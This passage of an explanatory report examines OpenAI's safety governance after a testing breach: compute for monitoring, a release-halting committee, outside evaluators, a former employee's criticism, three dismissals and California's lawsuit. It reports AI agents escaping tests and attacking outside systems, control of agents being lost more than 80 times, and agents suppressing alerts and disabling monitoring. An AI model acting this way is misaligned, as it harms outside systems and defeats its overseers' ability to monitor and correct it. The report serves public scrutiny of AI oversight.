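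| | Training | Safety | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| After moving 5–10% of all compute | 40–45 | 10–15 | 45 |
| After moving 5–10% of training compute | 45–47.5 | 7.5–10 | 45 |

Safety work has two or three times as much compute as before on the first reading, and one and a half to two times as much on the second. Either would be a large increase for most safety teams.

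It is also unclear how much of the compute went to monitoring. Suppose the developer in the table moves 5 units from training to safety, and uses half of the remaining 45 training units to run models practising tasks. If monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run them, as OpenAI estimated in August, monitoring would take 4.5 of the 5 units, leaving half a unit for all other safety work.

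Monitoring is real safety work, and the two employees had said it was missing. But this kind of monitoring is a running cost of training today's models. It would do little for the researchers OpenAI had promised compute to in 2023, who were trying to work out how to control much more capable models.

Newsroom America mentions no end date for the transfer and no minimum for safety's share. If OpenAI still resets its compute budgets every quarter, executives could reverse the transfer at the next budget meeting, and outsiders might not find out.

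### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal authority to stop a release. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reminded OpenAI's board that its plan to restructure the business was "subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. They allowed the restructuring that October, with conditions. The committee kept the power to require safeguards and to halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. It then had four members. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

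On paper, this is the veto that responsible-AI staff at older technology companies had asked for. The committee is not known to have used it. The published explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came from Jain, an executive, and concerned internal tests. An unused veto can still work, because executives may hold back a model they expect the committee to refuse. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee has that influence or approves everything. OpenAI could make this much clearer by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year and how often it asked for changes.

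Power over releases would also not have prevented the breach, which happened during testing. OpenAI's newer reviews cover the earlier stages, but the company writes only that its decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under that wording, managers could decide some cases by themselves.

OpenAI put the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, in charge of all safety governance in spring 2025. Around the same time, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The advisory group's leaders serve one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Short terms should make it harder for a leader to grow too close to the product teams, but they also leave little time to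 build the standing that Ilya Sutskever had used to argue for chips.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. They get access to some of the same material as its own researchers, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
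- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

This is far better access than a shared, rate-limited connection in the last days before a launch. METR may be able to learn how much compute actually goes to monitoring. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. But ITPro mentions no power for any evaluator to delay a release. And since OpenAI chose the four firms, Chan's worry about keeping a developer's goodwill still applies.

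### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson resigned in the week after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too risky to release. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he attacked iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and strengthening the safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures were growing as models became more capable.

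OpenAI justifies releasing models by arguing that society learns to cope with a technology by using it. Altman and Pachocki have compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, helped to spread the idea and now regrets it. In a post quoted by thezvi, he accepted that developers should learn from real use what they can't learn otherwise, but objected to releasing products with known flaws, which in his view "just speeds up shipping".

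Robinson wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Joshua Achiam publicly agreed that AI developers had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. His agreement is valuable because he was still at OpenAI and had not resigned in protest.

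Layers of protection are powerful, but one deadline can weaken them all. If three independent checks each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, all three will miss it in 1 of every 1,000 cases. If a launch date cuts every check short and each misses the flaw 30% of the time, all three will miss it in 27 of every 1,000 cases, though the company could still truthfully report that it had three layers.

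Robinson also doubted that a lack of time and money was the main obstacle. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that alignment was a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it. If he is right, a developer could double its safety compute and still be unable to make its next model safe. That would strengthen the case for delay, since researchers would need time to discover something new.

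OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was working to make sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to. Recent events support him on the last point. Robinson acknowledged that he had worked with a public relations firm, and his verdict on the culture is personal, but few people now outside the company have seen as many launches from within it.

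### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the same period. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers believe the real reason was their work on safety.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach. He said the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' letter, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says he took care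 to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI's research leaders said in a note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The company did not say what the breach was. It may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but outsiders therefore cannot judge who is right.

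Whoever is right, researchers who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired will probably say less to evaluators, even when talking to them is part of their work. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that the three also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, since METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI signed in November. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the people who do this work.

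### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and blamed the breach on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is an accusation of crowding out, and a court may eventually have to examine the evidence for it. No court has yet ruled on any part of the case.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance because it put a large number of people at risk, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks on outsiders.

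Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He has a point, because Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. But Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's models had the largest known number of worrying incidents.

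Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, for example by counting each customer who received a misleading statement. The other requests are more serious. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would be much harder for a later chief executive to drop than an internal rule.

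Some of the state's evidence in the suit comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The suit could therefore also discourage other developers from looking hard for problems or publishing what they find. Courts could reduce this risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty.

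### Attention after an incident

OpenAI was still adding safeguards four months after the breach, so its attention to safety had outlasted the first headlines. It is harder to say whether the breach itself kept safety on the agenda, because executives have not yet had a quiet half-year in which they could lose interest. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and California's did so in October, while new incidents kept coming to light.

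The attention has also gone mainly to the kind of failure that prompted it. Stronger test environments, more monitoring and alignment reviews would all make another escape less likely, but they would do less to stop a customer from using a model to design a weapon. American disaster spending similarly shifted towards relief after public criticism.

Some of the changes will last longer than others. OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems to work without the internet, which would take effort to undo. The agreements with evaluators will probably last at least until the first reports. Compute is the easiest thing to take back, and a pause ends as soon as executives are satisfied. Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier. The changes will face their hardest test when a rival releases a better model while OpenAI's next one is failing a safety review.

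Outsiders could check again in July 2027, a year after the breach. By then METR should be able to say whether the monitoring works, and OpenAI could report whether safety teams still have the compute that Chen described.
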